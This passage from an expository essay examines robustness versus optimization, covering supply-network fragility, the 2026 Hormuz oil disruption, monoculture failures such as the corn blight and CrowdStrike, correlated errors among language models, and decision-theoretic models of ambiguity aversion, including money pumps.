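The 2% and 1% are assumptions, and the model omits some things that favor Cautious. Spare machines can earn money in ordinary years when demand rises, lenders may charge fragile firms more, and a survivor can buy its failed rivals' factories cheaply. A safety margin lasts longer under competition when these benefits cover part of its cost.

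### Why supply networks can end up close to collapse

In the two-firm model, each firm's safety depends only on its own precautions. Most real firms also depend on their suppliers' precautions. Elliott, Golub and Leduc (2020), in *Supply Network Formation and Fragility*, modeled an economy in which each firm needs m essential inputs and has n possible suppliers for each. A supply relationship works with probability x, which they call its strength, and fails if, say, a shipment is late or a worker misreads an order. If a share r of the suppliers can produce, the share of their customers that can produce is

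(1 − (1 − xr)^n)^m.

Each supplier delivers with probability xr, so all n suppliers of one input fail with probability (1 − xr)^n. The firm needs at least one supplier to deliver for every input. Its suppliers have the same requirement, so the formula applies again at each tier of the supply chain. With two inputs and two suppliers for each, the formula gives the following shares of firms that can produce.

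| Strength of relationships | After 5 tiers | After 10 tiers | After very many tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| 85% | 90% | 87% | 86% |
| 84% | 87% | 83% | 0% |
| 80% | 74% | 42% | 0% |

The critical strength is 27/32, or about 84.4%. In a very long chain, 79% of firms can produce when strength is just above this level, and none can when it is below. The drop is more gradual in shorter chains, but in a chain with ten tiers, reducing strength from 90% to 80% still cuts the share of working firms by more than half. Adding a third supplier for each input lowers the critical strength to about 65%, while adding a third essential input raises it to about 90%.

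Firms can strengthen their relationships by visiting suppliers, checking odd orders or finding more partners. But each firm pays the whole cost, while its customers and their customers share the benefit. A firm also has less reason to invest when its suppliers are very reliable, because it needs only one working supplier per input. Elliott and colleagues prove that for a range of costs and levels of productivity, these private decisions leave the network at almost exactly the critical strength. (The proof needs at least three essential inputs, though two appear to be enough in their calculations.) A planner choosing for everyone would never stop there, because near the critical strength a little more investment raises output greatly. No single firm can obtain that gain, since its own investment barely affects the network.

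Slightly tighter credit or a growing backlog in the courts can then slightly weaken every relationship and stop nearly all production before firms have time to adjust. The same network withstands separate fires and strikes well. In this respect it resembles Carlson and Doyle's optimized forest, although nobody designed it.

A single failure can spread far. Elliott and colleagues cite two strikes at General Motors parts plants in 1998, which shut down 100 other parts plants and 26 assembly plants and reduced the company's earnings by $2.83 billion. They also cite a fire at a Philips semiconductor plant in 2000 that cost Ericsson hundreds of millions of dollars in sales, after which Ericsson left the mobile phone business. These cases show that failures spread between firms, but not that real supply networks operate near a critical strength.

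### The Hormuz disruption and the buffers firms added

A war that began on 28 February 2026 nearly closed the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route for much of the Middle East's oil. The International Energy Agency calls this the largest supply disruption in the history of energy markets. According to its *How global oil supplies have readjusted to help fill the huge gap* (2026), flows through the strait fell from about 20 million barrels a day to an average of 2.7 million between March and May. By June, producers in the region had lost more than 1.3 billion barrels of supply.

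Demand fell much less than this, in part because the world had large buffers. Supply had exceeded demand for a year before the war, which left 8.2 billion barrels in storage. China had stored so much that it could cut its crude imports by 40%. IEA members agreed to release 400 million barrels from emergency stocks, and Saudi Arabia more than doubled its exports from a Red Sea port by piping oil across the country. The buffers therefore came largely from a market surplus and from governments, which do not have to match a rival's prices to survive. A later IEA update reports that hostilities had resumed, but that Gulf producers' crude exports had recovered to more than 75% of their pre-war level by September.

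Many companies added stock after the disruption had begun. GEP, a supply-chain vendor that surveys 27,000 businesses each month, covers the increase up to June in its release *Safety Stockpiling Hits Highest Level in Over Three Years* (2026). *Manufacturers Build October Buffers as Supply Shortages Stay Elevated* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that GEP's measure of stockpiling in North America more than doubled between September and October. *The Iran war has companies stockpiling like the Pentagon* (Occhino, 2026) cites an August survey by the standards body BSI in which 81% of supply-chain professionals said their businesses were building buffers or about to.

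It is too early to know whether these buffers will last. The Swiss packaging company SIG added about €80 million of inventory in the first half of 2026, but Occhino reports that its finance chief left open whether it would run the stock down by the end of the year. Surveys also mix actions with plans. In PortNews' *DP World survey*, 59% of 103 supply-chain chiefs said they expected to increase inventories, not that they had done so. Extra stock also helps only if managers can use it in time. *Why a supply-chain backup plan can fail when disruption strikes* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes an October BSI study of more than 1,400 managers in which only 27% said they could act on the day of a disruption, and 44% said that slow or unclear approval processes prevented decisions.

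So far, this evidence fits the two-firm model. Firms are paying for buffers while the danger is obvious, but it will take several quiet years to show whether they keep them under competition. Stockpiling during a shortage can also move the problem to other firms by leaving them fewer parts, and GEP warns that full warehouses could reduce orders later.

### Corn blight and CrowdStrike

In a monoculture, many growers, firms or other users depend on the same thing, so a single fault can affect all of them at once. American corn in 1970 is the standard example. Breeders had widely used a type of cytoplasm, the part of the cell outside the nucleus, that makes corn male-sterile. This let them produce hybrid seed without removing the pollen-bearing tassels to prevent self-pollination. *Cytoplasm affects grain weight and filled-grain ratio in indica rice* attributes the southern corn leaf blight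 epidemic to this shared cytoplasm, which was susceptible to the disease. According to *Odyssey of environmental and microbial interventions in maize crop improvement*, one form of the fungus, race T, is particularly virulent on corn with this cytoplasm. *Digital decision support integrated with diagnostics and precision fungicide application* puts the damage in 1970–71 at 15% of the corn yield and more than $1 billion, or over $6 billion in today's money.

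The same thing happened with software on July 19, 2024, when a routine configuration update to CrowdStrike's program for detecting attacks on computers crashed Windows systems (CrowdStrike, *Executive Summary*, 2024). *The worst IT catastrophe ever* (Doan and Day, 2024) reports that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows devices. Microsoft said the effects were so broad because organizations that run critical services use CrowdStrike (Economy Middle East, *Microsoft reports CrowdStrike software update affected 8.5 million Windows devices*). The small share of computers affected therefore did not mean a low risk for airports.

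Each of these organizations had bought the program to be more robust against attackers. For any one of them, this may well have been the right decision, even accounting for faulty updates. But when many organizations choose the same protection, it can make the whole system less robust. Here they all failed on the same day, and an organization whose own computers kept working could still lose its suppliers.

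Selection may not restore variety after such a failure. If an event like the corn blight came once a century and caused a permanent 15% loss, avoiding it would add only about 0.16 percentage points to annual growth, less than a tenth of the growth Cautious gives up for its spare capacity. A temporary computer crash is even less likely to eliminate a firm. Selection can therefore keep producing monocultures whose failures are expensive for society, as long as few of the firms involved go out of business.

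### When every firm uses the better algorithm

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a monoculture can do harm even when nothing unusual happens. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm ranks the candidates with either its own evaluator or a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate still available.

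Suppose there are three candidates, one excellent and two of no use to either firm. A firm's own evaluator ranks them correctly half the time and at random otherwise, independently of the other firm's evaluator. The algorithm ranks them correctly 70% of the time and at random otherwise.

| Ranking methods | Each firm's chance of hiring the excellent candidate | Chance that either firm does |
|---|---|---|
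| Both use their own evaluators | 46% | 92% |
| One uses the algorithm | 54% with the algorithm, 41% without | 95% |
| Both use the algorithm | 45% | 90% |

A firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both have reason to use it. But when both use it, each does slightly worse than if neither did. If the shared ranking wrongly puts a poor candidate first, the second firm has no independent opinion that might correct the mistake. The firms' combined result is best when only one of them uses the algorithm.

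Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem gives two conditions under which this can happen. First, when two independent rankings disagree about the top candidate, each ranking's first choice must be better on average than its second. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when the first firm uses a less accurate ranking. If both conditions hold, then for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will adopt even though it leaves them jointly worse off.

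A sufficiently accurate algorithm does not have this problem. In the example above, both firms are better off with the algorithm once it is right more than 75% of the time. Even at 70%, the loss is less than two percentage points. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a tight bound on the total loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare there, but leaves the question open for other models of monoculture.

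### Shared errors between language models

Firms could avoid this problem by choosing different language models, but only if the models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set, answered by 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so agreement above chance does not by itself mean that the models share an origin. But models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often.

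More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and architecture. So if every buyer picks one of the most accurate models available, competition on accuracy will tend to make their failures more alike.

Kim and colleagues also simulated job markets in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently and at random, only 0.3% would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Not all of this increase is due to error, because accurate rankings would also place the same weak applicants near the bottom.

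Later studies have found similar overlap. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but correct answers were often outvoted. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

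Measuring models in pairs can still understate how often they all fail together. Suppose three models each miss half the questions, and any two of them miss the same question a quarter of the time, as independent models would. All three might then miss the same question a quarter of the time, or they might never do so. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves the general point and measures how often entire groups of models fail. All 67 models tested, from 21 providers, missed 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, while a standard calculation from the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% figure rests on only 17 problems, with a confidence interval of 3.0% to 8.1%. No method that selects one of the models' answers, including a majority vote, can be right on a problem that all of them miss.

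Models from different companies do not reliably make different errors. In a fact-checking experiment, *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a Gemma model and a large Qwen model made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. Replacing the judge with a different model raised accuracy most, by 10 percentage points, when the two models' errors overlapped least, and by 3 points when they overlapped most, though the comparison covered only six arrangements. An organization that wants a second model as a hedge therefore has to test where the two models fail together, and may have to accept one that is less accurate on its own.

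## Whether robust behavior is expected-utility maximization in another form

An organization that pays for a less accurate second model as a hedge may be maximizing expected profit, with a realistic estimate of how often the first model fails. One could redescribe most of the cautious behavior in the earlier sections this way. If the redescription always works, the dispute between robustness and optimality is only about words. How widely it works depends on whether the agent's probabilities, its utility function, or neither must stay the same from one choice to the next.

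### Caution when the odds are known

When the odds are known, a maximizer is cautious if its utility function is concave, meaning that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. A gamble's average utility is then lower than the utility of its average payoff. If utility is the square root of the payoff, an even chance of $100 or nothing has an average utility of 5. A sure $25 has the same utility, so the maximizer would accept $25 for a gamble that pays $50 on average.

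Whether an agent with concave utility prefers Hedged depends on how concave the utility is. If Narrow and Hedged pay money and model A is 80% likely, an agent with square-root utility values Narrow as much as a sure 85 and Hedged as much as a sure 78, so it still chooses Narrow. Logarithmic utility, which matches long-run growth under shared risk, ranks Hedged above Narrow. Defenders of robustness can accept this, because they are mainly concerned with cases where nobody knows the odds.

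### Undominated rules and their priors

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald found a much more general link between sensible behavior and maximization. A decision rule specifies what to do after each possible observation. One rule dominates another if it does at least as well on average in every state of the world and better in at least one. A rule is admissible if no other rule dominates it, and Bayesian if it has the highest expected utility for some prior. Under certain conditions, every admissible rule is Bayesian or a limit of Bayesian rules, a result known as the complete class theorem.

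Suppose Left pays 10 if A is true, Right pays 10 if B is true, each pays nothing otherwise, and Middle pays 4 either way. An agent that compares only the worst payoff of each option takes Middle. Middle doesn't maximize expected payoff under any prior, since either Left or Right always has an expected payoff of at least 5. But Middle is also dominated, because tossing a coin between Left and Right gives an expected payoff of 5 in both states.

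The general argument is geometric. Each option is a point on a graph, with its payoff under A on one axis and its payoff under B on the other. Choosing between options by coin toss fills in the space between the points and makes a convex shape. An undominated option lies on the upper right edge of this shape, where a straight line can touch it without cutting through. The slope of that line gives the relative probabilities of A and B for which the option has the highest expected payoff.

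According to Duanmu and Roy's *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (2016), every admissible rule is Bayesian if there are finitely many states and losses are finite. The theorem needs more conditions when there are infinitely many states. The version in *Aggregation of Pareto optimal models* (2021) requires that the set of states be compact (roughly, closed and bounded), that each rule's average loss vary continuously with the state, and that the set of achievable losses include its lower boundary. Wald's own conditions were stricter in some respects. According to *Towards Machine Wald* (2015), Lucien Le Cam later removed the requirements that losses be bounded and that the set of decisions be compact.

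When the conditions fail, an admissible rule may have no prior. Suppose a statistician has one observation x, drawn from a normal distribution with a variance of one, and must estimate its mean, which could be any number. The penalty is the squared error. The estimate x is admissible, but it isn't Bayesian. If the prior for the mean is normal with an average of zero and a variance of K, the Bayesian estimate is

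[K / (K + 1)] × x.

This is 0.9x when K is 9 and 0.99x when K is 99, so it approaches x as K grows but never reaches it. To get x itself, the statistician would have to treat every real number as equally likely, which no ordinary probability distribution can do.

A limit of Bayesian rules can also be a bad rule. Charles Stein showed that when a statistician estimates three or more normal means at once, using the raw observations as the estimates is a limit of Bayesian rules, but another rule has lower expected total squared error whatever the true means are.

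The theorem strongly supports the view that robust agents are maximizers, but it establishes only that a suitable prior exists for each admissible rule. The agent need not believe that prior, as with the equal-weight rule, and a different decision problem may require a different prior.

Admissibility can fail to rule out any decision rule. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) considers a policy maker who uses data to decide whether to adopt a treatment. If enough data would reveal the treatment's effect, the only undominated rules are threshold rules, which adopt the treatment when the estimate exceeds some cutoff. But if even unlimited data would only narrow the effect down to a range, every rule is undominated, so knowing that the policy maker follows an undominated rule doesn't help an observer predict what the policy maker will do.

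### The prior behind a worst-case choice

If an agent can randomize and its set of distributions is closed and convex, John von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that its maxmin choice also maximizes expected payoff under a single distribution in that set. This distribution, called the least-favorable prior, is the one under which the best achievable expected payoff is lowest. For example, an agent that allows any probability of A from 50% to 90% takes Hedged, and so does an ordinary maximizer who thinks A is 50% likely.

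But the least-favorable prior depends on which options are available. Suppose the agent allows every probability of A from zero to one. If it can choose only between Narrow and Hedged, its least-favorable prior is certainty that B is true. If it is also offered Contrarian, which pays 60 if A is true and 100 if B is, a maximizer certain of B would take the new option. The maxmin agent instead takes Hedged with probability 80% and Contrarian with probability 20%, for an expected payoff of 76 under either model.

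A maximizer could make that choice only if it thought A was 60% likely, which would make Hedged and Contrarian worth 76 each and Narrow worth 74. So the prior that fits the agent's behavior has risen from zero to 60% without any new evidence about A. Each choice is optimal for some prior, but no single prior makes both optimal.

### From multiplier preferences to exponential utility

Multiplier preferences, in which the agent considers every distribution but charges for its distance from a reference distribution q, have a closer link to expected utility. The agent values an option by finding the distribution p that minimizes

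Σ pᵢuᵢ + λ Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ),

where uᵢ is the option's utility in state i and λ is the penalty parameter. Setting the derivatives to zero, with the probabilities summing to one, gives the adverse distribution

pᵢ = qᵢ exp(−uᵢ/λ) / Z, where Z = Σ qᵢ exp(−uᵢ/λ).

The states where the option does worst gain the most probability. Putting this p back into the first expression cancels the utilities and leaves

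V = −λ log Z = −λ log E_q[exp(−u/λ)].

V rises whenever the average of −exp(−u/λ) rises, so the agent ranks options exactly as an expected-utility maximizer would if it fully trusted q and had the utility function −exp(−u/λ).

With the 80% probability of A as the reference, the formulas give the following results for Narrow and Hedged.

| Penalty parameter λ | Value of Narrow | Value of Hedged | Adverse probability of B for Narrow | Adverse probability of B for Hedged |
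|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 84 | 78 | 44% | 22% |
| 50 | 69 | 78 | 71% | 23% |
| 20 | 37 | 78 | 99% | 29% |

At λ = 20, the agent evaluates Narrow as if B were almost certain and Hedged as if B were 29% likely. These can't both be its beliefs about B, so if we keep the original utilities, the agent has a different "prior" for each option. We can instead keep the 80% probability and describe the agent as an ordinary maximizer with a more concave utility function.

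Control engineers found this equivalence long before economists used it. QuantEcon's *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing*, a lecture on work by Hansen, Sargent and Thomas Tallarini, traces the exponential criterion to David Jacobson in 1973 and later to Peter Whittle. In linear systems with quadratic penalties, a controller with this criterion follows the same rule as one that prepares for an opponent who can disturb the system but is penalized for doing so. *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2004) relates several such games to maxmin expected utility.

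When an option's utility is normally distributed with mean μ and variance s², the formula reduces to μ − s²/(2λ). The adverse distribution lowers the mean by s²/λ, and the penalty for using that distribution adds back half of that amount. An observer who sees the agent subtract a multiple of the variance can't tell whether the agent dislikes variance or distrusts its model.

### A ticket on a coin and a ticket on A

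That equivalence holds as long as every choice is a gamble on the same uncertain states, but it can fail when the agent also faces gambles with known odds. Hansen and Sargent describe how Savage's axioms undermined the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty, because anyone who obeys the axioms acts on definite personal probabilities. If such a person judges an event with unknown odds to be 50% likely, they treat a bet on it exactly like a bet on a fair coin.

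Suppose someone can choose one of three tickets. One pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads, another if a claim A is true, and the third if A is false. They prefer the coin ticket to either of the others. If they maximize expected utility and give A probability p, preferring the coin ticket to the ticket on A means that p is below one half. Preferring it to the ticket against A means that 1 − p is also below one half, but no value of p satisfies both conditions. The shape of their utility function makes no difference, because every ticket pays either $100 or nothing.

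Ellsberg's two urns each let people bet on red or black. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Most people don't care which color they bet on within either urn, but they strictly prefer to bet on the urn with known contents (Strzalecki, 2011, *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*).

Maxmin expected utility fits these choices. If the person allows any probability of A between 30% and 70%, either uncertain ticket has a 30% chance of winning in the worst case, compared with 50% for the coin ticket. Multiplier preferences also fit, because the person applies the penalty only to the unknown odds. If each dollar is worth one unit of utility and the reference probability of A is one half, the coin ticket is worth $50, while either uncertain ticket is worth about $38 with λ = 100 and about $14 with λ = 20.

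Strzalecki shows that nobody can distinguish multiplier preferences from expected utility by observing choices if the gambles all have known odds or all have unknown odds. But an agent with a finite λ has one utility function for gambles with known odds and a more concave one for gambles with unknown odds, so it violates expected utility when it compares the two kinds.

Multiplier preferences can produce the usual choices in Ellsberg's other urn, with 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow ones, if the agent treats the number of black balls as the unknown, so that each bet has a known chance of winning for each possible number. They can't if the agent treats the color of the drawn ball as the unknown, because they then obey Savage's sure-thing principle, under which the ranking of two bets can't change when both gain the same prize for yellow. Maxmin expected utility can produce the usual choices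 in either case.

A defender of expected utility can also redescribe the prizes. If "$100 won at known odds" is a better outcome than "$100 won at unknown odds", someone who prefers the ticket with known odds may be maximizing expected utility. A person who hates feeling ignorant could really value the two outcomes differently. But if an observer can split outcomes this finely after each surprising choice, no choice can count as evidence against maximization.

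### Variational and smooth preferences

Fabio Maccheroni, Massimo Marinacci and Aldo Rustichini's variational preferences include several of these rules as special cases. The agent values an option at

V = min over p of [ expected utility under p + c(p) ],

where c(p) is the penalty for considering the distribution p. If c is zero for one distribution and infinite for all others, the agent maximizes expected utility. If it is zero throughout a closed, convex set and infinite outside it, the agent follows maxmin expected utility. If it is λ times the relative entropy, the agent has multiplier preferences. Strzalecki adds that Markowitz's mean-variance preferences belong to the same class.

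These special cases make different predictions about larger stakes. If every payoff in the example is ten times as large, a maxmin agent with a fixed set of probabilities makes the same choice as before, because all the expected payoffs grow tenfold. A multiplier agent with λ = 100 switches from Narrow to Hedged, because it now values Narrow at about 211 and Hedged at about 770. If every payoff instead rises by 1,000, neither agent changes its choice, but an agent with logarithmic utility switches from Hedged to Narrow.

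Under the smooth preferences that Peter Klibanoff, Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed in 2005, an agent takes all its models into account instead of judging an option by its worst case. It assigns probabilities to the models, calculates the option's expected utility under each, applies a concave function φ to these utilities, and averages the results using the probabilities. Suppose an agent thinks the chance of A is equally likely to be 50% or 90%. Narrow then has an expected payoff of 62.5 or 108.5, and Hedged has one of 75 or 79. If φ is the logarithm, Narrow is worth about 82 and Hedged about 77, so the agent takes Narrow, although a maxmin agent with the same two models would take Hedged. With a more concave φ, such as −exp(−x/20), the smooth agent takes Hedged too.

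A smooth agent has a single probability distribution over its models and updates it by Bayes' rule. It is close to an expected-utility maximizer, but it dislikes uncertainty about which model is right more than it dislikes known risk. If φ is linear, this difference disappears and the agent maximizes expected utility.

### When every model is wrong

In the cases so far, the true probabilities could be among those the agent considers. Suppose instead that a firm believes either 1% or 10% of deliveries fail and considers the two rates equally likely, but the true rate is 3%. After 300 deliveries with nine failures, Bayes' rule makes the 1% model about 1,100 times as likely as the 10% model, so the firm is 99.9% sure that the failure rate is 1%, a third of the true rate.

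Nine failures should have made the firm suspicious, since a 1% rate would produce that many only about 0.4% of the time. But Bayes' rule compares the firm's models with each other without testing whether any of them is good enough. The firm could fix this problem by allowing every rate between zero and one, but that larger set of models will also be wrong if failures cluster because all the trucks use the same bridge.

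As with Doyle's controller, somebody has to think of the missing possibility before adding it can help. Savage intended his theory for what he called small worlds, in which the agent can list the relevant states and consequences before choosing. An agent outside a small world can still act as if it had a prior, but Savage's theorem no longer gives it a reason to trust that prior.

Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues model an agent that knows its models are approximations. With relative entropy as the measure of distance, and Q as the set of models the agent takes seriously, their rule reduces to

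V = min over q in Q of −λ log E_q[exp(−u/λ)].

The agent calculates an option's multiplier value under each of its models and keeps the lowest. The table below shows how this caution about model error combines with doubt about the odds.

| What the agent allows for | Value of Narrow | Value of Hedged |
|---|---|---|
| A at 80%, with λ = 100 | 84 | 78 |
| A between 70% and 90%, no fear of model error | 85.5 | 77 |
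| A between 70% and 90%, with λ = 100 | 70 | 77 |

Neither doubt alone makes the agent give up Narrow, but the two together do. In the last row, it rejects Narrow even though Narrow has the higher expected payoff at every probability from 70% to 90%. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues use this kind of choice to define the fear of misspecification. They prove that, among agents who follow their general rule, those who always choose an option with the higher expected payoff under every one of their models are exactly the maxmin agents. With relative entropy as the penalty, the agent still follows its models when they all agree on a simple bet. If one event is at least as likely as another under every model, it is willing to bet on the first rather than the second for the same prize.

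In their account, the agent has two rankings. In the first, an option is better than another only if it does at least as well under every model after the adjustment for misspecification, so the agent may be unable to rank some pairs. Thornley describes gaps of this kind. The second ranking governs what the agent does and fills the gaps cautiously. The agent takes a sure payoff unless the uncertain option is better in the first ranking. So an agent can always be ready to choose without having a considered preference between every pair of options.

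Defenders of maximization can still describe part of this behavior as expected-utility maximization. If Q contains one model, the formula is again expected utility with an exponential utility function. If Q contains several models, it is maxmin expected utility with that function. But the agent's choices between gambles with known odds would reveal the original utilities, as the coin tickets did.

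The penalty also doesn't give the agent better information about its errors. Suppose the delivery firm is now sure of the 1% model but applies the penalty. If a failed delivery would cost 1.1λ, the firm acts as if about 3% of deliveries failed, which happens to be the true rate. If a failed delivery would cost 5λ, the firm acts as if 60% failed. The adjustment depends on the size of the loss and would be the same whether the true rate was 1% or 20%.

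### What the redescription predicts

If every behavior maximizes some utility function, as Shah argues, calling an agent a maximizer predicts nothing about its behavior. The label also can't support the claim that competition favors maximizers, since the agents that fail would be maximizers too.

Holding the utilities fixed while choosing a new prior for each problem adds little. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2018) gives an example of how such a description can fit one choice and fail on the next. In the example, a robot delivering 1,000 cupcakes falls down the stairs and knows that either one or ten of them have broken.

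| | One broken | Ten broken | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 10,000 | −10,000 | 10,000 |
| Go back | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Check first | 5,001 | −4,999 | 4,999 |

A robot that follows minimax regret checks first. A maximizer would do the same only if it put the probability of one broken cupcake between 49.99% and 50.01%. If a passer-by then truthfully reports that the first 100 cupcakes are intact, the maximizer raises that probability to about 72% and continues without checking. A robot that keeps both hypotheses and updates each separately still checks, because each hypothesis still gives probability 1 to its own number of broken cupcakes. It would check even if it heard that the first 990 were intact.

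The robust rule's failure to learn is a serious weakness. Halpern and Leung fix it by weighting each hypothesis by how well it predicted the evidence. After the report, the weight on the hypothesis that ten cupcakes are broken falls to about 0.39. This lowers the largest weighted regret of continuing to about 3,900, and the robot continues. If observations keep coming from a stable source, its choices converge to those of an expected-utility maximizer, so the two kinds of agent differ mainly while data are scarce.

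A description does make predictions if an observer can measure its parameters in one set of choices and use them in another. Strzalecki shows how to do this for multiplier preferences. The observer infers how concave someone's utility is for known risks from the price they put on the coin ticket, and then infers λ from the price they put on the ticket on A. Suppose they value the coin ticket at $50, have also priced a ticket whose unknown odds they judged to be even, and have a reference probability of 80% for A in the choice between Narrow and Hedged. The model predicts that they will choose Hedged if their price for the ticket with unknown odds was below about $34, and Narrow if it was higher. A wrong prediction would count against the model, or at least against the assumption that λ is the same in both settings.

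Even broad theories exclude some behavior. *The Behavioral Implications of Statistical Decision Theory* (Furtado, 2022) derives axioms for a large class of models in Wald's tradition and shows that some natural-seeming decision rules are incompatible with all of them. Ordinary expected utility excludes much more if the probabilities and the utility of money must stay the same across choices. Ellsberg's choices contradict this version, which is also the most useful one for predicting what an agent will do next.

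Robust decision-making and expected-utility maximization can sometimes produce the same behavior, so telling them apart requires another kind of evidence. Hansen, Sargent and Tallarini fitted a model of saving to American data from 1970 to 1996. As QuantEcon explains, a household that fears its income model is wrong saves more as a precaution, while a less patient household saves less. These effects can cancel exactly, so a fearful, less patient household can consume and save the same amounts as a more patient one that trusts its model. But the fearful household demands a higher return for holding risky assets. Economists can therefore use asset prices to tell the two apart, as long as the rest of the model is right.

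## Whether robust preferences can be exploited through a sequence of choices

Reactions to information, like asset prices, can distinguish a robust agent from an expected-utility maximizer. A maximizer that updates by Bayes' rule never pays to avoid free information, since it can always ignore what it hears. An agent that judges options by their worst case sometimes pays to avoid it, because it expects the information to change its mind in a way it doesn't want. Critics of ambiguity aversion regard this as a serious flaw, and if rivals can profit from it, competition should remove such agents.

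### A ticket that loses value whatever the agent hears

Suppose a ticket pays 100 if a fair coin lands heads, and each unit of money is worth one unit of utility. Let U be an event independent of the coin, such as a new drug passing its trial. The agent knows only that U has a probability u between 0.3 and 0.7. Under maxmin expected utility, the ticket is worth 50, because every distribution the agent considers gives heads a probability of one half.

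Someone who knows both results now tells the agent whether heads and U match, meaning that both are true or both are false. The chance of a match is ½u + ½(1 − u), which is one half whatever u is. After a match, the probability of heads is

½u / ½ = u,

and after a mismatch it is 1 − u. Either way, the agent now knows only that the probability of heads is between 0.3 and 0.7, so the ticket is worth 30.

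Statisticians call this widening of a probability dilation. *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) cites an example from the statistician Peter Walley, in which someone tosses a fair coin twice and the second toss may depend on the first in any way. Before the first toss, the second has a 50% chance of landing heads. Afterward, the chance could be anything from 0% to 100%, because the second toss might be certain to repeat the first or certain to differ from it. This belief can be reasonable, but it causes trouble for an agent that judges options by their worst case.

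Suppose the agent can swap the coin ticket for a sure 40 after it hears the answer. It will swap whichever answer it hears, because it will then value the ticket at only 30. Before hearing the answer, it values the ticket at 50 and would rather keep it. If it foresees the swap, it will pay up to 10 not to hear the answer.

A maximizer would not pay to avoid the answer, whichever probability in the agent's set it used. If u is 0.3, the maximizer takes the 40 after a match and keeps the ticket, then worth 70, after a mismatch. That averages 55, so it would pay up to 5 to hear the answer. It would pay the same if u is 0.7. If u is between 0.4 and 0.6, it has no reason to swap after either answer, so hearing the answer does no harm. The maxmin agent therefore pays to avoid information that is useful or harmless under every distribution it considers.

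Grünwald and Halpern explain such changes of mind by imagining a bookie who chooses the distribution that hurts the agent most. The agent plans as if the bookie had to choose u before the answer comes. Keeping the ticket is then worth 50, because a low u makes heads unlikely after a match but likely after a mismatch. Once the answer comes, the agent acts as if the bookie could choose u after seeing it. The bookie would choose 0.3 after a match and 0.7 after a mismatch, so the ticket is worth 30 either way.

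### Elga and Gustafsson's money pump

Elga and Gustafsson (2026) argue in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* that the problem extends far beyond maxmin. Earlier arguments of this kind assumed more about the agent, for example that it obeys a modified version of Savage's axioms or fails to foresee its own later choices. Elga and Gustafsson assume that its preferences are complete and transitive, both before and after it learns something. They also assume that, for some pair of prizes, it prefers a bet on H to a bet on U and a bet against H to a bet against U. The maxmin agent meets this condition if H is the coin landing heads, since it values both coin bets at 50 and both bets involving U at 30.

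Their main assumption about learning is Learning Elimination. Once an agent learns something, its ranking of two acts depends only on their outcomes in the cases that are still possible. For example, someone who knows that the winning lottery number is 5 or 18 can compare two tickets by what they pay on those numbers. Savage's sure-thing principle instead restricts what an agent prefers before it learns anything. Many theories of ambiguity aversion reject the sure-thing principle but are compatible with Learning Elimination.

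Now suppose the agent learns whether H and U match. If they match, a bet on H pays the same as a bet on U in every remaining case, and a bet against H pays the same as a bet against U, so the agent is indifferent between the bets in each pair. If they don't match, H is true exactly when U is false, so a bet on H pays the same as a bet against U, and a bet against H pays the same as a bet on U.

Because its preferences are complete, the agent must rank the bet against H and the bet against U after a mismatch. There are two possibilities:

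- It strictly prefers the bet against H. Since that bet now pays the same as a bet on U, and a bet against U pays the same as a bet on H, it also prefers the bet on U to the bet on H. This reverses its original preference for the bet on H, which a match would have turned into indifference.
- It likes the bet against U at least as much. Its original preference for the bet against H over the bet against U is then gone after either answer.

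In both cases, the agent knows in advance that, whatever it hears, it will lose a preference it now has. Elga and Gustafsson show how to build a money pump from any such reversal. The agent that prefers the coin ticket to a sure 40, but will prefer the 40 after either answer, faces these choices.

1. The agent holds the coin ticket. It can pay 1 to keep the ticket and hear nothing, or it can refuse.
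2. If it refuses and hears that H and U match, it can keep the ticket or swap it for 40.
3. If it refuses and hears that they do not match, it can again keep the ticket or swap it for 40.

An agent that turns down every offer keeps the ticket and pays nothing. But a sophisticated agent, which predicts its own later choices and takes them into account, sees that it will end up with 40 if it refuses to pay, and with a ticket worth 50, minus the 1, if it pays. It therefore pays, and however the coin lands, it is 1 poorer than if it had turned down every offer.

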